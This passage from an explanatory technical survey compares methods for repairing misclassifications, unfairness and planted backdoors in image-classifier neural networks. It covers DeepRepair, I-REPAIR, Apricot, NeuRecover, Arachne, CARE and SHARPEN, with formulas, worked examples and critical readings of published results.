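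DeepRepair first sorts the failures into five clusters and draws style images from all of them. It chooses failure j in a cluster with a probability proportional to

1 − (distance of j from the cluster's centre ÷ sum of all such distances in the cluster)

Yu and colleagues intended this factor to favour typical failures. But with about 200 failures in a cluster, it is 0.995 for an image at the average distance and 0.990 for one twice as far out. This preference is tiny, so clustering mainly ensures that each of the five clusters supplies its share of styles. In 33 of 45 comparisons, the version with clusters repaired more failures than the version that drew styles at random.

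The method then makes two altered copies of every training image. Each copy blends the original with several versions of it that have gone through a chain of one to three random operations. Only the first operation in a chain can be a style transfer. The others are ordinary changes such as rotation and shifting, which save time and reduce the risk that the network learns one particular style too closely. Training uses the loss

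loss = loss on the original image + λ × disagreement between the network's answers to the original and its two copies

where λ sets how much consistency matters. Apart from the style transfer, this is an existing augmentation method, AugMix.

Yu and colleagues corrupted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs in 15 ways, each at five strengths, which gave 50,000 images per corruption. They randomly picked 1,000 of the images that a network got wrong to guide the repair, and tested on the remaining failures, which numbered between 3,614 and 27,218. The original network got all of these wrong, so accuracy on them is the repair rate for unseen failures of the same kind. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned with AugMix, adding the 1,000 failures to its training data, and tested a repair method they call Few-shot, which appears to be FSGMix. The table shows two of the 15 corruptions on three network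 designs.

| Network and corruption | Few-shot | AugMix | DeepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, Gaussian noise | 15.65% | 36.19% | 55.19% |
| AllConvNet, defocus blur | 11.00% | 47.91% | 68.98% |
| DenseNet, Gaussian noise | 13.34% | 48.18% | 61.51% |
| DenseNet, defocus blur | 12.18% | 64.63% | 71.97% |
| WideResNet, Gaussian noise | 12.52% | 65.59% | 67.80% |
| WideResNet, defocus blur | 10.85% | 79.36% | 74.99% |

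These are good repair rates, and the test design is stricter than HUDD's. The difference between the last two columns is the contribution of the style transfer. It is about 20 points for AllConvNet, the weakest of the three networks, and close to nothing for WideResNet, where AugMix did slightly better on several corruptions. The Few-shot figures are not far from the 10% expected from random guessing among ten labels.

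The repaired networks kept their accuracy on clean photographs, and DenseNet and WideResNet improved. Repairing AllConvNet for one corruption helped about as much with the others. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the claim that the method learns the particular look of the failures. Much of the gain probably comes from training on more varied images, whatever their style. Every corruption in the experiment was synthetic, although Yu and colleagues present the method as a repair for real operating conditions.

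FSGMix uses the failures more indirectly. According to You and colleagues, it estimates the distribution of the failures from a few samples and uses this estimate to set the augmentation parameters. It then makes two altered copies of every training image and fine-tunes on the originals and copies together. Like DeepRepair, it needs the original training data but no new labels beyond those of the failures. But it depends on ready-made alterations that can imitate the condition. Yu and colleagues developed DeepRepair's style transfer because they thought a limited list of such alterations would miss many real failures.

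### Choosing which weights to train

All of these methods need the original training data, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic network may never see that data. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio proposed I-REPAIR for this situation in *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*. The tool repairs a finite set of misclassified inputs using only those inputs and some that the network classifies correctly.

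I-REPAIR first uses gradients to estimate how strongly each weight influences the failures and how strongly it influences the correct cases. It selects the weights with more influence on the failures and trains only these, which adds a switch m to the ordinary training step:

new weight = old weight − m × learning rate × gradient

where m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for every other weight.

A small example shows why the selection should help. Suppose that the loss on the failures has a gradient of 0.8 for weight 1 and 1.0 for weight 2, and that the loss on the correct cases has gradients of −0.1 and −0.9. The opposite signs mean that a change which helps the failures hurts the correct cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on weight 1 lowers the loss on the failures by about 0.064 and raises the loss on the correct cases by about 0.008. A step on weight 2 lowers the first by about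 0.1 but raises the second by about 0.09. Ordinary fine-tuning moves both weights, and moves weight 2 further. A simple score that separates them is

score = size of the gradient on the failures ÷ size of the gradient on the correct cases

which is 8 for weight 1 and about 1.1 for weight 2. The score equals the improvement on the failures per unit of damage to the correct cases.

This reasoning holds only for small steps, and it is harder to apply to well-trained networks. Training stops near a point where the average gradient over the training data is close to zero, so changing almost any weight can look harmless to the correct cases until the weight has moved some distance. The size of the step therefore matters as much as the choice of weights. Changing only selected weights may also leave some failures unfixed, because they may need changes elsewhere in the network. You et al. found that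 methods that can change the whole network generally fixed more failures than those that change a few weights.

Apricot allows all the weights to change, but it gets the direction of the change from other networks. It needs the original training data and enough computing power to train a collection of sub-models, each on a random part of that data with the same training procedure. The sub-models are weaker than the full network, but they do not all make the same mistakes. For each failure, Apricot divides them into those that answer correctly and those that do not, and averages each weight within the two groups. Yu and colleagues describe how the method combines the two averages, and You and colleagues describe the direction, towards the correct sub-models and away from the incorrect ones. Together these give an update of the form

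new weight = old weight + η × (average in correct sub-models − average in incorrect sub-models)

where η is a small constant. If a weight is 0.50, the correct sub-models average 0.60 and the incorrect ones 0.40, then η = 0.1 moves it to 0.52. After the adjustment, Apricot trains the network on the full training set again and repeats the cycle.

The argument for this resembles the argument for voting. If each sub-model is more likely than not to get a failure right, their combined tendency should be right too. But Apricot combines the sub-models' weights rather than their answers, and a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights, so the average of several good sets of weights can be a poor set. Averaging also makes sense only if a given neuron does roughly the same job in every sub-model, which is more likely when they all start training from the same initial weights. The further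 training after each adjustment will repair some of the damage, so Apricot too needs a control with the same extra training. Fahmy and colleagues put Apricot's improvement in accuracy at less than 2%.

NeuRecover uses the network's own training history instead of sub-models. It looks for an earlier saved version that correctly classified an input the final version gets wrong, then compares the two versions to decide which weights to change. This takes little extra work, but the developers must have kept the earlier versions.

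### Removing the training data behind the failures

The methods so far assume that the network needs more data or better weights. Tanno and colleagues instead assumed that some of its training data are harmful, such as images that are mislabeled or badly distorted. They aimed to find the examples that led to the observed failures and remove their influence without retraining the network from scratch.

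The formulation scores a group C of training examples by how much the failures F would benefit if the training data D had never contained it:

r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D)

Here p(F | D) is the probability of the correct labels for the failures, given what the network learned from D. A positive score means that removing a group of training examples would help. Calculating the score directly is infeasible because it would require training a new network for every possible group.

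Tanno and colleagues therefore turned the question round. They update the network once, on the failures, and check which training examples it now finds less likely. With an approximation that treats the examples separately, the score of a single training example z becomes

r(z) = log p(z | original weights) − log p(z | weights after learning the failures)

Suppose the original network gives a training image's label, "7", a probability of 0.8, and this drops to 0.2 once the network has learned the failures. The score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4, so the image conflicts with the failures and its label may be wrong. An image whose label rises in probability from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about −0.05 and stays in the training set. One update of the network is enough to score every training example.

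The update on the failures must not erase everything else that the network has learned. For this Tanno and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from research on teaching networks new tasks without loss of the old ones. It maximises

log p(F | weights) − (N ÷ 2) × sum over all weights of [importance × (change in the weight)²]

where N is the number of training examples. The importance of a weight is the average of its squared gradients, one for each training example. Squaring before averaging solves the problem that afflicts a plain average, in which positive and negative gradients cancel. The penalty here does the work that correct cases do in the loss with α: it protects existing behaviour, but through the weights and without showing the network any correct case.

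Removal uses the same objective, except that the first term becomes −log p(C | weights). This term pushes the network to unlearn the harmful examples, while the penalty keeps the other weights near their old values. A simpler alternative is to fine-tune the network on the remaining training data. The approach needs the original training data and labelled failures, but no new images.

The experiments used 3,000 training images of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Tanno and colleagues swapped some labels between classes that are easy to confuse, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. They used half of the test failures to find harmful examples and the other half to judge the repair. Removing the examples that the EWC score ranked highest and fine-tuning on the rest raised accuracy on the unseen failures more than removal by two older scoring methods did, without harming performance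 on inputs the network had already classified correctly. All the scoring methods did better than removing random examples, a necessary comparison because the original network had got all these failures wrong, so almost any change would correct a few. On the digits, about 20 failures were enough to find examples worth removing.

On the digits, removing about 1,000 examples selected by the score worked better than removing every wrong label that Tanno and colleagues had planted. In another experiment, they left the labels unchanged and added random noise to 30% of the images in four of the ten classes. The score selected few of the noisy images, and removing the noisy images had little effect on the failures. Most of the selected examples came from the other classes, and many were ambiguous, such as badly written digits. One was a real 3 that the dataset labels as a 5. Removing the selected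 examples gave the largest gain on unseen failures. Tanno and colleagues suggest that this was partly because it made the classes more balanced, since the noise had left four of them with fewer usable images and the removal reduced the number in the others.

An ambiguous but correctly labelled digit is not a mistake in the data, and removing it helps only because of what else the dataset contains. The method therefore identifies examples whose removal would help with these particular failures, but those examples are not necessarily at fault. It also cannot help when the training data are merely incomplete. For example, removing images would not have taught Fahmy and colleagues' head-position network about new faces.

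The EWC objective removed examples more effectively than an older one-step method on the digits. On the photographs, its accuracy on the failures was 5% higher, while the older method was less than 1% more accurate on the inputs that had been right before. In a preliminary test, Tanno and colleagues also combined removal with direct fine-tuning on the failures, which had greatly reduced accuracy on its own. The combination gave the best trade-off between correcting failures and preserving correct answers.

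## How does Arachne search for a patch to a few weights?

Arachne repairs a network without further training or access to the original training data. A developer supplies the trained network, some inputs it gets wrong and some it gets right. Arachne picks about ten weights and tries new values for them, running the changed network on these inputs each time to see whether it does better. Sohn and colleagues borrowed this approach from program repair tools such as GenProg, which use a buggy program's failing and passing tests in the same way.

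Arachne first appeared in 2019, and Sohn and colleagues published a largely rebuilt version in a journal in May 2023. This version's algorithm has two steps, localisation and search.

### Choosing the weights

Localisation computes two numbers for every weight. The gradient loss is the size of the loss gradient for that weight, so it shows how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the loss. The forward impact estimates how much the weight contributes to the network's output:

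forward impact = (activation × weight ÷ sum of activation × weight over all connections into the same neuron) × gradient of the output with respect to that neuron

Here the activation is the average output of the neuron at the start of the connection. Suppose a neuron receives an activation of 2 through a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 1 through a weight of 3. The two connections contribute 1 and 3, or 25% and 75% of the total. If the network's output rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in this neuron's output, multiplying each share by 0.4 gives forward impacts of 0.1 and 0.3.

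Sohn and colleagues use both forward impact and gradient because a weight that strongly influences the output is not necessarily responsible for the error. They suspect that choosing by gradient alone picks weights with little forward impact, which the search must change drastically to correct the error, doing more damage to the network's answers on other inputs.

Arachne computes both numbers on the failures and again on a random sample of correct inputs of the same size. It then combines the two results for each:

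ratio = value on the failures ÷ (1 + value on the correct inputs)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the ranking depend on the scale of the gradients. For example, if two weights have gradients of 0.8 and 1.0 on the failures and 0.1 and 0.9 on the correct inputs, their ratios are 0.73 and 0.53, and the first weight ranks higher, as it should. If all four gradients were ten times smaller, the ratios would be 0.079 and 0.092, and the second weight would rank higher, although the balance between help and harm would be the same. Gradients on correct inputs are often small in a well-trained network. The ratio is then close to the gradient on the failures alone, so the correct inputs have little effect on which weights are chosen.

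Localisation ends by keeping the Pareto front, the set of weights that no other weight beats on both ratios.

| Weight | Gradient-loss ratio | Forward-impact ratio | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | No, B is higher on both |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |

With a Pareto front, the developer does not have to decide how much each ratio counts or how many weights to select. In the experiments, the front contained an average of 7.6 weights for the clothes classifier, 11.6 for the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier and 14.3 for a classifier of German traffic signs. The front can also include odd candidates, such as weight A, which hardly affects the output.

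### Searching for new values

Arachne searches with differential evolution, a method for optimising lists of real numbers. Each candidate patch is a list with one new value for each selected weight. Arachne starts with 100 candidates and draws each weight's new values from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in its layer.

In each generation, Arachne tries to replace every candidate X. It picks three other candidates at random, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and builds a trial candidate from them, one weight at a time:

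trial value = value in X₁ + F × (value in X₂ − value in X₃)

F is a random number between 0.5 and 1, redrawn each generation. If the three candidates have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for some weight and F is 0.75, the trial value is 0.2 + 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. Each weight has a 0.7 probability of getting a new value this way and otherwise keeps its value from X, though at least one weight always changes. The trial replaces X if its fitness is at least as high.

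The formula adjusts the step size automatically. At first the candidates differ a lot, so the steps are large and the search covers a wide area. As the candidates gather around good values, the steps shrink and the search becomes finer.

The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the best candidate has not changed for ten generations. It runs at most about 10,000 trials, each of which requires running the network on every input in the repair set. Even so, a repair took two to seven minutes for the photograph classifiers and about 23 minutes for the traffic-sign classifier.

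As Sohn and colleagues describe it, the starting candidates do not include the original weights. So although the fittest candidate never gets worse from one generation to the next, it may end up no better than the original weights. The network confused one pair of traffic signs slightly more often after the repair, even on the images Arachne had used to make it.

### Scoring a candidate patch

The fitness function gives each input a score between 0 and 1:

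score = 1 if the patched network's answer is right, and 1 ÷ (1 + loss) if it is wrong

fitness = sum of scores on the correct inputs + α × sum of scores on the failures

The correct inputs here are all those in the repair set that the original network got right, and α is normally 10. Suppose there are 100 correct inputs and two failures. The best patch so far keeps all the correct inputs right and fixes one failure. The other failure still has a loss of 1, so it scores 0.5. A new trial fixes both failures but breaks three correct inputs, each with a loss of 1.

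| | Score on correct inputs | Score on failures | Fitness with α = 10 | Fitness with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best patch so far | 100 | 1.5 | 115 | 101.5 |
| New trial | 98.5 | 2 | 118.5 | 100.5 |

The trial wins with α = 10 but not with α = 1. At these losses, with α = 10, a newly broken input lowers the score by 0.5 and a newly fixed failure raises it by 5, so one more fix can offset up to ten new errors.

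The score jumps to 1 when an answer becomes right, however confident the network is. If the answer is wrong, the right label has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69 and the score is at most 0.59. Sohn and colleagues chose this score so that the search could not raise the fitness by making the network more confident on inputs it already gets right. But a patch can also bring many correctly classified inputs close to being misclassified without lowering its fitness, and the network may then misclassify similar inputs outside the repair set.

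Differential evolution can use a jump like this because it only compares the fitness of two candidates, whereas ordinary fine-tuning follows the gradient and cannot. Sohn and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the weights that Arachne had selected, with the failures weighted by α, and it barely changed the network. They think that gradient descent works badly on a rough optimisation landscape. A simpler possible explanation is that ten weights need large changes to affect any answer, and fine-tuning takes small steps. I-REPAIR also trains only selected weights by gradient descent, so the result is not a general argument against doing so.

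### The first version

In Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Arachne could change only the weights that feed the output layer. It ranked these weights by their gradient on the failures, kept a fixed number of the top-ranked ones, and selected those on the Pareto front of gradient and forward impact (activation × weight). Localisation did not use the correct inputs.

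The search method was particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate drifts through the space of possible values and remembers the best point it has visited:

new velocity = χ × (old velocity + r₁ × (own best point − current point) + r₂ × (best point of all candidates − current point))

The candidate then moves by its new velocity. Here χ is a constant that slows it down, and r₁ and r₂ are random.

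The fitness function was also different:

fitness = (failures fixed + 1) ÷ (loss on failures + 1) + (correct inputs kept + 1) ÷ (loss on correct inputs + 1)

This function can give a higher score to a patch that makes the network worse. With 100 correct inputs and a loss of 0.1 on them, the second term is 101 ÷ 1.1, or 91.8. Suppose a patch fixes no failures and breaks three of these inputs, but makes the network more confident on the rest, so the loss falls to 0.05. The second term rises to 98 ÷ 1.05, or 93.3. With two failures, the first term can never exceed 3, so it has little effect on the total. The later function removes both problems by limiting each score to 1 and weighting the failures with α.

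### Testing the localisation

In the planted-fault test, Sohn and colleagues altered one weight with noise and checked how high the later localisation ranked it, repeating this 30 times for each network. They scored the ranking by AUC (area under the curve), which for a single planted weight is the share of the other weights that rank below it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

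| Network | Arachne's localisation | Gradient loss only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Clothes | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
| Traffic signs | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

The gradient alone is nearly as good on two of the three networks. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is because a single weight affected more answers in those networks, with an average of 4.94% for the traffic signs compared with 0.17% for the clothes. They also chose the planted weights from those with an above-average gradient to the output, which makes the task easier for any method that uses gradients.

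An AUC of 0.9945 looks nearly perfect, but the clothes classifier has 79,400 weights, so on average about 440 others rank above the planted one, although a few bad runs could account for much of that. Ranking by the gradient alone puts about 6,100 above the planted weight. Arachne changes about eight weights in this network, so the patch would often leave out the planted weight unless that weight ranked far higher than the average suggests.

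A more practical test is whether the chosen weights lead to a good patch for natural failures. In each of 30 runs, as before, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of each network's failures and ran the same search on weights chosen in each of the three ways. The table shows the share of those failures that the patch fixed and the net change in the number of correct answers over the whole test set.

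| Network | Arachne's localisation | Gradient loss only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10.8% fixed, net −14.4 | 13.6% fixed, net −103.4 | 1.7% fixed, net +9.1 |
| Clothes | 8.7% fixed, net −17.2 | 9.5% fixed, net −20.0 | 5.4% fixed, net −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% fixed, net +7.5 | 10.7% fixed, net −8.1 | 0.9% fixed, net +4.8 |

Localisation clearly matters for the photographs, where the gradient-only patches fixed slightly more than Arachne's but did seven times as much net damage. But randomly chosen weights gave the best net result on two of the three networks, because changing them did almost nothing. So Arachne's localisation finds weights that can alter the answers in question, with less damage than the gradient alone. In this test, though, its patches still lost correct answers on the photographs and the clothes.

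The repair rates are low partly because there were many kinds of failure. A patch of a dozen weights cannot correct cats labelled as dogs, ships labelled as planes and every other confusion at once. Sohn and colleagues give much the same explanation for the traffic signs, which have 43 labels. Arachne does far better with one kind of mistake at a time. Among the photographs used for the repair, it fixed 83% of the cats that the network had labelled as dogs, and much of this gain carried over to unseen images.

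### What a larger α costs

Sohn and colleagues tested the effect of α by repairing the most frequent confusion in each dataset with different values. For the photographs, this was cats labelled as dogs. With α = 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α = 1, the rise was only 5.7% and the fall 3.8%. For clothes, the most frequent confusion was shirts labelled as T-shirts. With α = 10, accuracy on shirts rose by 18.81 points and accuracy on T-shirts fell by 24.4, and with α = 1 both changed by less than a point. The traffic signs showed the same pattern with much smaller changes.

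Fixing the targeted mistake cannot account for the whole gain on cats. The half of the test set used to judge the repair should hold about 500 cats, and the network had labelled about 104 of them as dogs. Fixing all of those would raise accuracy on cats by about 21 points. The other 19 points must come from cats that the network had given other labels, so the patch probably made the network more likely to output "cat" in general. This would also explain the loss on dogs. Such a patch moves the boundary between the two labels without making the network better at telling cats from dogs.

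A shifted boundary can still be worth having if one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other. Sohn and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels faces as male or female and makes more mistakes on women, who appear in only 22.41% of its images. With α = 2, Arachne reduced the error rate on women from 13.2% to 11.5% but raised it on men from 2.7% to 5.6%. Among 1,000 faces in the same proportions, that would mean about 4 fewer errors on women and 23 more on men. The gap between the two error rates narrowed, mostly because the classifier got worse on men.

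The right value of α also depends on the data, because the fitness function adds up scores instead of averaging them. For the photographs, the repair half of the test set contained about 3,600 correctly classified images and about 104 cats labelled as dogs. The cats make up about 22% of the highest possible fitness with α = 10, but less than 3% with α = 1. A developer with fewer failures, or more correctly classified images, would need a larger α to give the failures the same share. Sohn and colleagues chose α by trial, settling on 2 for the faces and 1 for the airline tweets. They suspect that networks with only two or three labels overfit more easily when α is large.

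### Using the training history

*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) is designed to reduce the number of correct answers that a repair breaks. It compares the final network with the version saved one epoch earlier and sorts the inputs in the repair set into two groups. Regressed inputs are those that the earlier version got right and the final network gets wrong, and improved inputs are the reverse. The idea is that an input the network once got right should be fairly easy to fix, and that the weights behind the recent improvements should stay as they are.

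NeuRecover then makes five ranked lists of weights and keeps the same number from the top of each. One list ranks the weights by how much they changed in the last epoch. Two rank them by gradient and by forward impact on the regressed inputs, and two more do the same for the improved inputs. NeuRecover selects the weights that are on all of the first three lists, except those that are also on both lists for the improved inputs.

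Suppose weights a and b both changed a lot and rank high on both lists for the regressed inputs. If b also ranks high on both lists for the improved inputs, NeuRecover selects only a. This rule is stricter than Arachne's Pareto front, which includes a weight with an extreme value on just one measure.

However, the last epoch of training gives a direct clue to which weights to change only for images that the network had classified correctly one epoch earlier. Tokui and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for ten epochs. It misclassified 2,542 test images, of which 734 (29%) had been right one epoch earlier. For a much larger network trained on traffic signs, the share was only 7%.

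Tokui and colleagues kept the particle swarm search but changed its fitness function to use the share of failures fixed and the share of correct inputs that stayed correct. Arachne uses raw counts, so the size of each group matters more there. Their α multiplies the term for the correct inputs, so raising it makes the repair more cautious, the reverse of Arachne's α. They also sampled the correct inputs with the largest loss, reasoning that if these borderline cases stay right, the easier ones will too.

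Tests by Arachne's developers suggest that the fitness function matters at least as much as the history. When they restored the 2019 function and kept the rest of the method, the share of correct inputs that the repair broke rose from 4.1% to 18.7% on one photograph classifier, and from 1.5% to 20.1% on one clothes classifier. Leaving out the lists for the improved inputs also increased that share on seven of nine networks, but by less. On the eight-layer photograph classifier, it reduced the share from 5.0% to 2.1%.

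NeuRecover often broke less than a quarter as many answers as Arachne in these experiments, but no code for Arachne was available, so Tokui and colleagues wrote their own copy, based on the 2019 version. They criticise Arachne for ignoring the correct inputs during localisation, but the later version uses them. Many of the networks were also far from fully trained, and one classified only 53.8% of traffic signs correctly. An unfinished network still changes a lot from one epoch to the next, which suits NeuRecover because it learns from those changes.

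### Measuring a neuron's causal effect

In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) start from a property the network should have, whereas Arachne starts from a list of wrong answers. Their tool, CARE, handles three kinds of property. A fairness property limits how much the probability of a favourable answer may differ between groups such as men and women. A safety property restricts the outputs for certain inputs, for example in a system that prevents aircraft collisions. The third property is the absence of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network so that any input with a certain mark gets the label the attacker wants.

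CARE first checks whether the network has the property. If it does not, CARE estimates the average causal effect of every hidden neuron on the unwanted behaviour. For a cause x with two settings and an outcome y, the definition is

average causal effect = expected y when x is forced to 1 − expected y when x is forced to 0

Fixing a neuron's output, whatever the earlier layers compute, shows how that neuron affects the network's final output. Only observing the neuron could mislead, just as patients who take a medicine may recover more often simply because doctors give it to younger people. Assigning the medicine regardless of age removes that influence. CARE ranks the neurons by their effect, keeps the top 10% and adjusts their weights with particle swarm optimisation. It stops when the network passes the check, when ten searches in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 iterations.

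Gradients and causal effects both measure how a network responds to a forced change in one part of it. The gradient measures the response to a very small change. The causal effect measures the response to a large one, which is useful because a repair may need to change a neuron's output by a large amount. Sun and colleagues argue that causal effects are a better guide to repair because gradients show only statistical correlation, but this overstates the difference between the two. Neither measure shows that a neuron is at fault, since a neuron can strongly affect the unwanted behaviour and also be essential for correct answers.

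Sun and colleagues report that CARE improved fairness by 61.91% on average, cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to less than 1%, and reduced violations of safety properties to less than 1%. They aim to keep the repaired network close to the original, and define distance as the probability that the two networks answer the same input differently. In practice they measure the difference in accuracy instead, which can be small even when many answers have changed.

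### The Shapley-guided method of 2026

In April 2026 a different group published SHARPEN, which differs from CARE in how it ranks neurons and how it searches. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, rank neurons by their Shapley values, a game theory concept for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. Suppose neuron A alone would raise the output by 4, neuron B alone by 2, and both together by 10. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. B adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the joint increase of 10.

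Exact values require trying every combination of neurons, which is impossible in a large network. SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which estimates all the values in a single backward pass by comparing the neurons' outputs with those for a set of ordinary inputs. To locate a backdoor, it does this for the same marked image in the infected network and in a clean one:

suspicion of a neuron = size of (its value in the infected network − its value in the clean network)

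SHARPEN averages these scores over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, and then selects the highest-scoring neurons within them.

SHARPEN searches with CMA-ES, which draws candidate changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. It also learns which changes work well together, so if raising one weight helps only when another is lowered, it soon draws most of its candidates that way. The search starts from the original weights and tries to minimise an objective with four parts: the remaining unwanted behaviour, the loss of accuracy, the distance of the neurons' outputs from their normal values, and the size of the changes. The developer has to set how much each part counts, so SHARPEN has several such constants, while Arachne has only α.

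Sun and colleagues score each repair by adding the percentage fall in the unwanted behaviour to the percentage change in accuracy. The table gives averages. VGG13 and VGG16 are older designs for image classifiers. The adversarial images came from FGSM, a one-step attack.

| Task | Unwanted behaviour | Accuracy | SHARPEN's score | Best rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 | −98.7% | −0.95% | 97.77 | 93.15 (APRNN) |
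| Backdoors, ResNet18 | −99.97% | +4.67% | 104.60 | 94.04 (INNER) |
| Backdoors, VGG16 | −91.9% | −5.3% | 86.61 | 83.13 (APRNN) |
| Adversarial images, two networks | −97.4% | −0.5% | 96.89 | 91.11 (CARE) |
| Unfairness, five tests | −78.05% | −1.84% | 76.21 | 64.39 (IDNN) |

SHARPEN came first in every row and took an average of 80 seconds per backdoor repair, against 13,655 for CARE. CARE cut the success of backdoor attacks by about 98% on VGG13 and about 94% on ResNet18, but by almost nothing on VGG16. SHARPEN's repairs also lowered accuracy on VGG16, by 11.3% for one type of backdoor. SHARPEN's largest margin on backdoors, on ResNet18, depends on a faulty figure. INNER, which uses small diagnostic models to find the neurons to repair, supposedly raised that network's accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would take it above 100%.

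For adversarial images, Sun and colleagues generated the attacks beforehand, then used some of the successful ones for the repair and the rest for testing. They apparently did not attack the repaired networks again, so the result shows that the networks resist the earlier attacks, but new ones might still succeed.

SHARPEN's localisation test is more convincing. Sun and colleagues ran the same search on the most suspicious neurons, on random ones and on the least suspicious ones. For a backdoor in VGG13, the attack success rate fell by 99.12% with the most suspicious neurons, and by about half a percent or less with either of the others. The difference was just as large for adversarial images. Unfairness between racial groups fell by 90.80% with the most suspicious neurons, but also by 36.36% with random ones. Replacing CMA-ES with another search method, RACOS, reduced unfairness further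 on average, by 87.40%, but lowered accuracy more. These results suggest that the choice of neurons matters more than the choice of search algorithm.

However, a backdoor resembles a bug in ordinary code much more than a misclassified image does. An attacker put it there, and the researchers could compare the infected network with a clean copy from before the attack. A developer who had such a copy could use it instead of repairing the network, but for ordinary failures there is no copy that gets everything right. The nearest substitute is the versions from earlier in training that NeuRecover uses. Sun and colleagues did not test SHARPEN on ordinary misclassifications or compare it with Arachne, and they say its main limitation is the computation needed to estimate Shapley values in very large models.

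## Do repairs reach failures they were not shown?

The exact inputs in a repair set rarely come up again, so a repair is useful mainly if it also fixes failures outside that set. How hard this is depends on how closely the new failures resemble the old ones. Researchers have tested repairs on unseen failures of the same type (such as other cats that the network labels as dogs), unseen failures of any type, and failures from another source (such as images with a different kind of noise). Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on the first two kinds, using the same three networks, and the repair rates differ greatly between them.

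### Other failures of the same type

For the same-type test, Sohn and colleagues split the test images in half. For each of a network's 30 most frequent error types, they ran Arachne on all the failures of that type in one half, then counted how many failures of that type the patch fixed in the other half. The table gives average results for a few of the most frequent types.

| Network | Error type | Fixed in the repair half | Fixed in the unseen half |
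|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Cats labelled as dogs | 86 (83%) | 74 (71%) |
| Photographs | Dogs labelled as cats | 35 (51%) | 39 (57%) |
| Photographs | Cars labelled as trucks | 35 (78%) | 22 (49%) |
| Clothes | Shirts labelled as T-shirts | 49 (75%) | 38 (59%) |
| Clothes | Pullovers labelled as coats | 38 (88%) | 31 (72%) |
| Traffic signs | Most frequent error | 9 (53%) | 8 (47%) |

Sohn and colleagues divided the repair rate on the unseen half by the rate on the repair half. For cats labelled as dogs, the result was 71% ÷ 83%, or about 86%. The average over the ten most frequent types of error was 88% for the photographs and 76% for the clothes. Over all 30 types, it was 79% for the photographs and 71% for the clothes. These averages leave out the types that Arachne could not repair at all, which were three of the 30 for the clothes and none for the photographs.

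Across the ten patches for the photographs, Arachne fixed about 65% of the failures it used to build them and 59% of the unseen ones. But it started from the original network for each patch, so no single network had all these improvements. A developer who wanted them all would have to combine patches with opposing effects, such as one that makes the network choose "cat" over "dog" more often and another that does the reverse.

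The results for traffic signs were erratic. The ratio averaged 137% over the ten most frequent types, which would mean that patches worked better on unseen failures than on the ones they were built from, but the standard deviation was larger than the average. The network made only 17 mistakes of the most frequent type in the repair half, and 11 to 16 of most of the others. A single image changes such a repair rate by six to nine points, so these results are weak evidence of whether the patches repair unseen failures.

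Sohn and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare Arachne with Apricot, which adjusts all the weights towards those of sub-models that answer correctly and then trains the network further. They tested both on the three most frequent error types of each of five networks. On average, Arachne fixed 61.3% of the unseen failures of the targeted type, and Apricot fixed 10.2%.

The comparison was set up in a way that favours Arachne. Apricot is meant to raise overall accuracy, so Sohn and colleagues changed it to adjust the weights only when the targeted error appeared. Each Apricot repair took 1.5 to 10 hours, so they ran it once for each error type, compared with 30 times for Arachne. They also cut its additional training from 20 epochs to five and stopped it early if it made no progress. On two of the three photograph networks, Apricot changed nothing. If the average gives all 15 cases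 equal weight, Apricot fixed about 17% in the other nine. Sohn and colleagues suggest that Apricot's developers had tested it on networks that were not fully trained, which are easier to improve.

Arachne had the higher repair rate, but it lowered test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases, and by about 0.8 points on average across all 15. Apricot raised accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, entirely because of the third photograph network, where it gained between 1.2 and 2.3 points. Arachne lost between 1.1 and 2.4 points on that network. This experiment supports using Arachne only when a developer needs to make one particular mistake rarer.

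### Other failures of any type

Arachne's results are much weaker when the failures are mixed. In the random-tenth experiment, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of each network's failures, whatever their type. They reported the repair rate on that tenth and on all the failures together. The second figure includes the failures that Arachne was given, but simple arithmetic removes them. For the photographs, the repair rate was 10.8% on the given tenth and 7.4% overall, so the rate on the unseen failures was

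(7.4% − 0.1 × 10.8%) ÷ 0.9 = 7.0%

The table applies the same calculation to the clothes, and to patches for weights that Sohn and colleagues chose by gradient alone.

| Network and choice of weights | Given failures fixed | Unseen failures fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Arachne | 10.8% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Photographs, gradient only | 13.6% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
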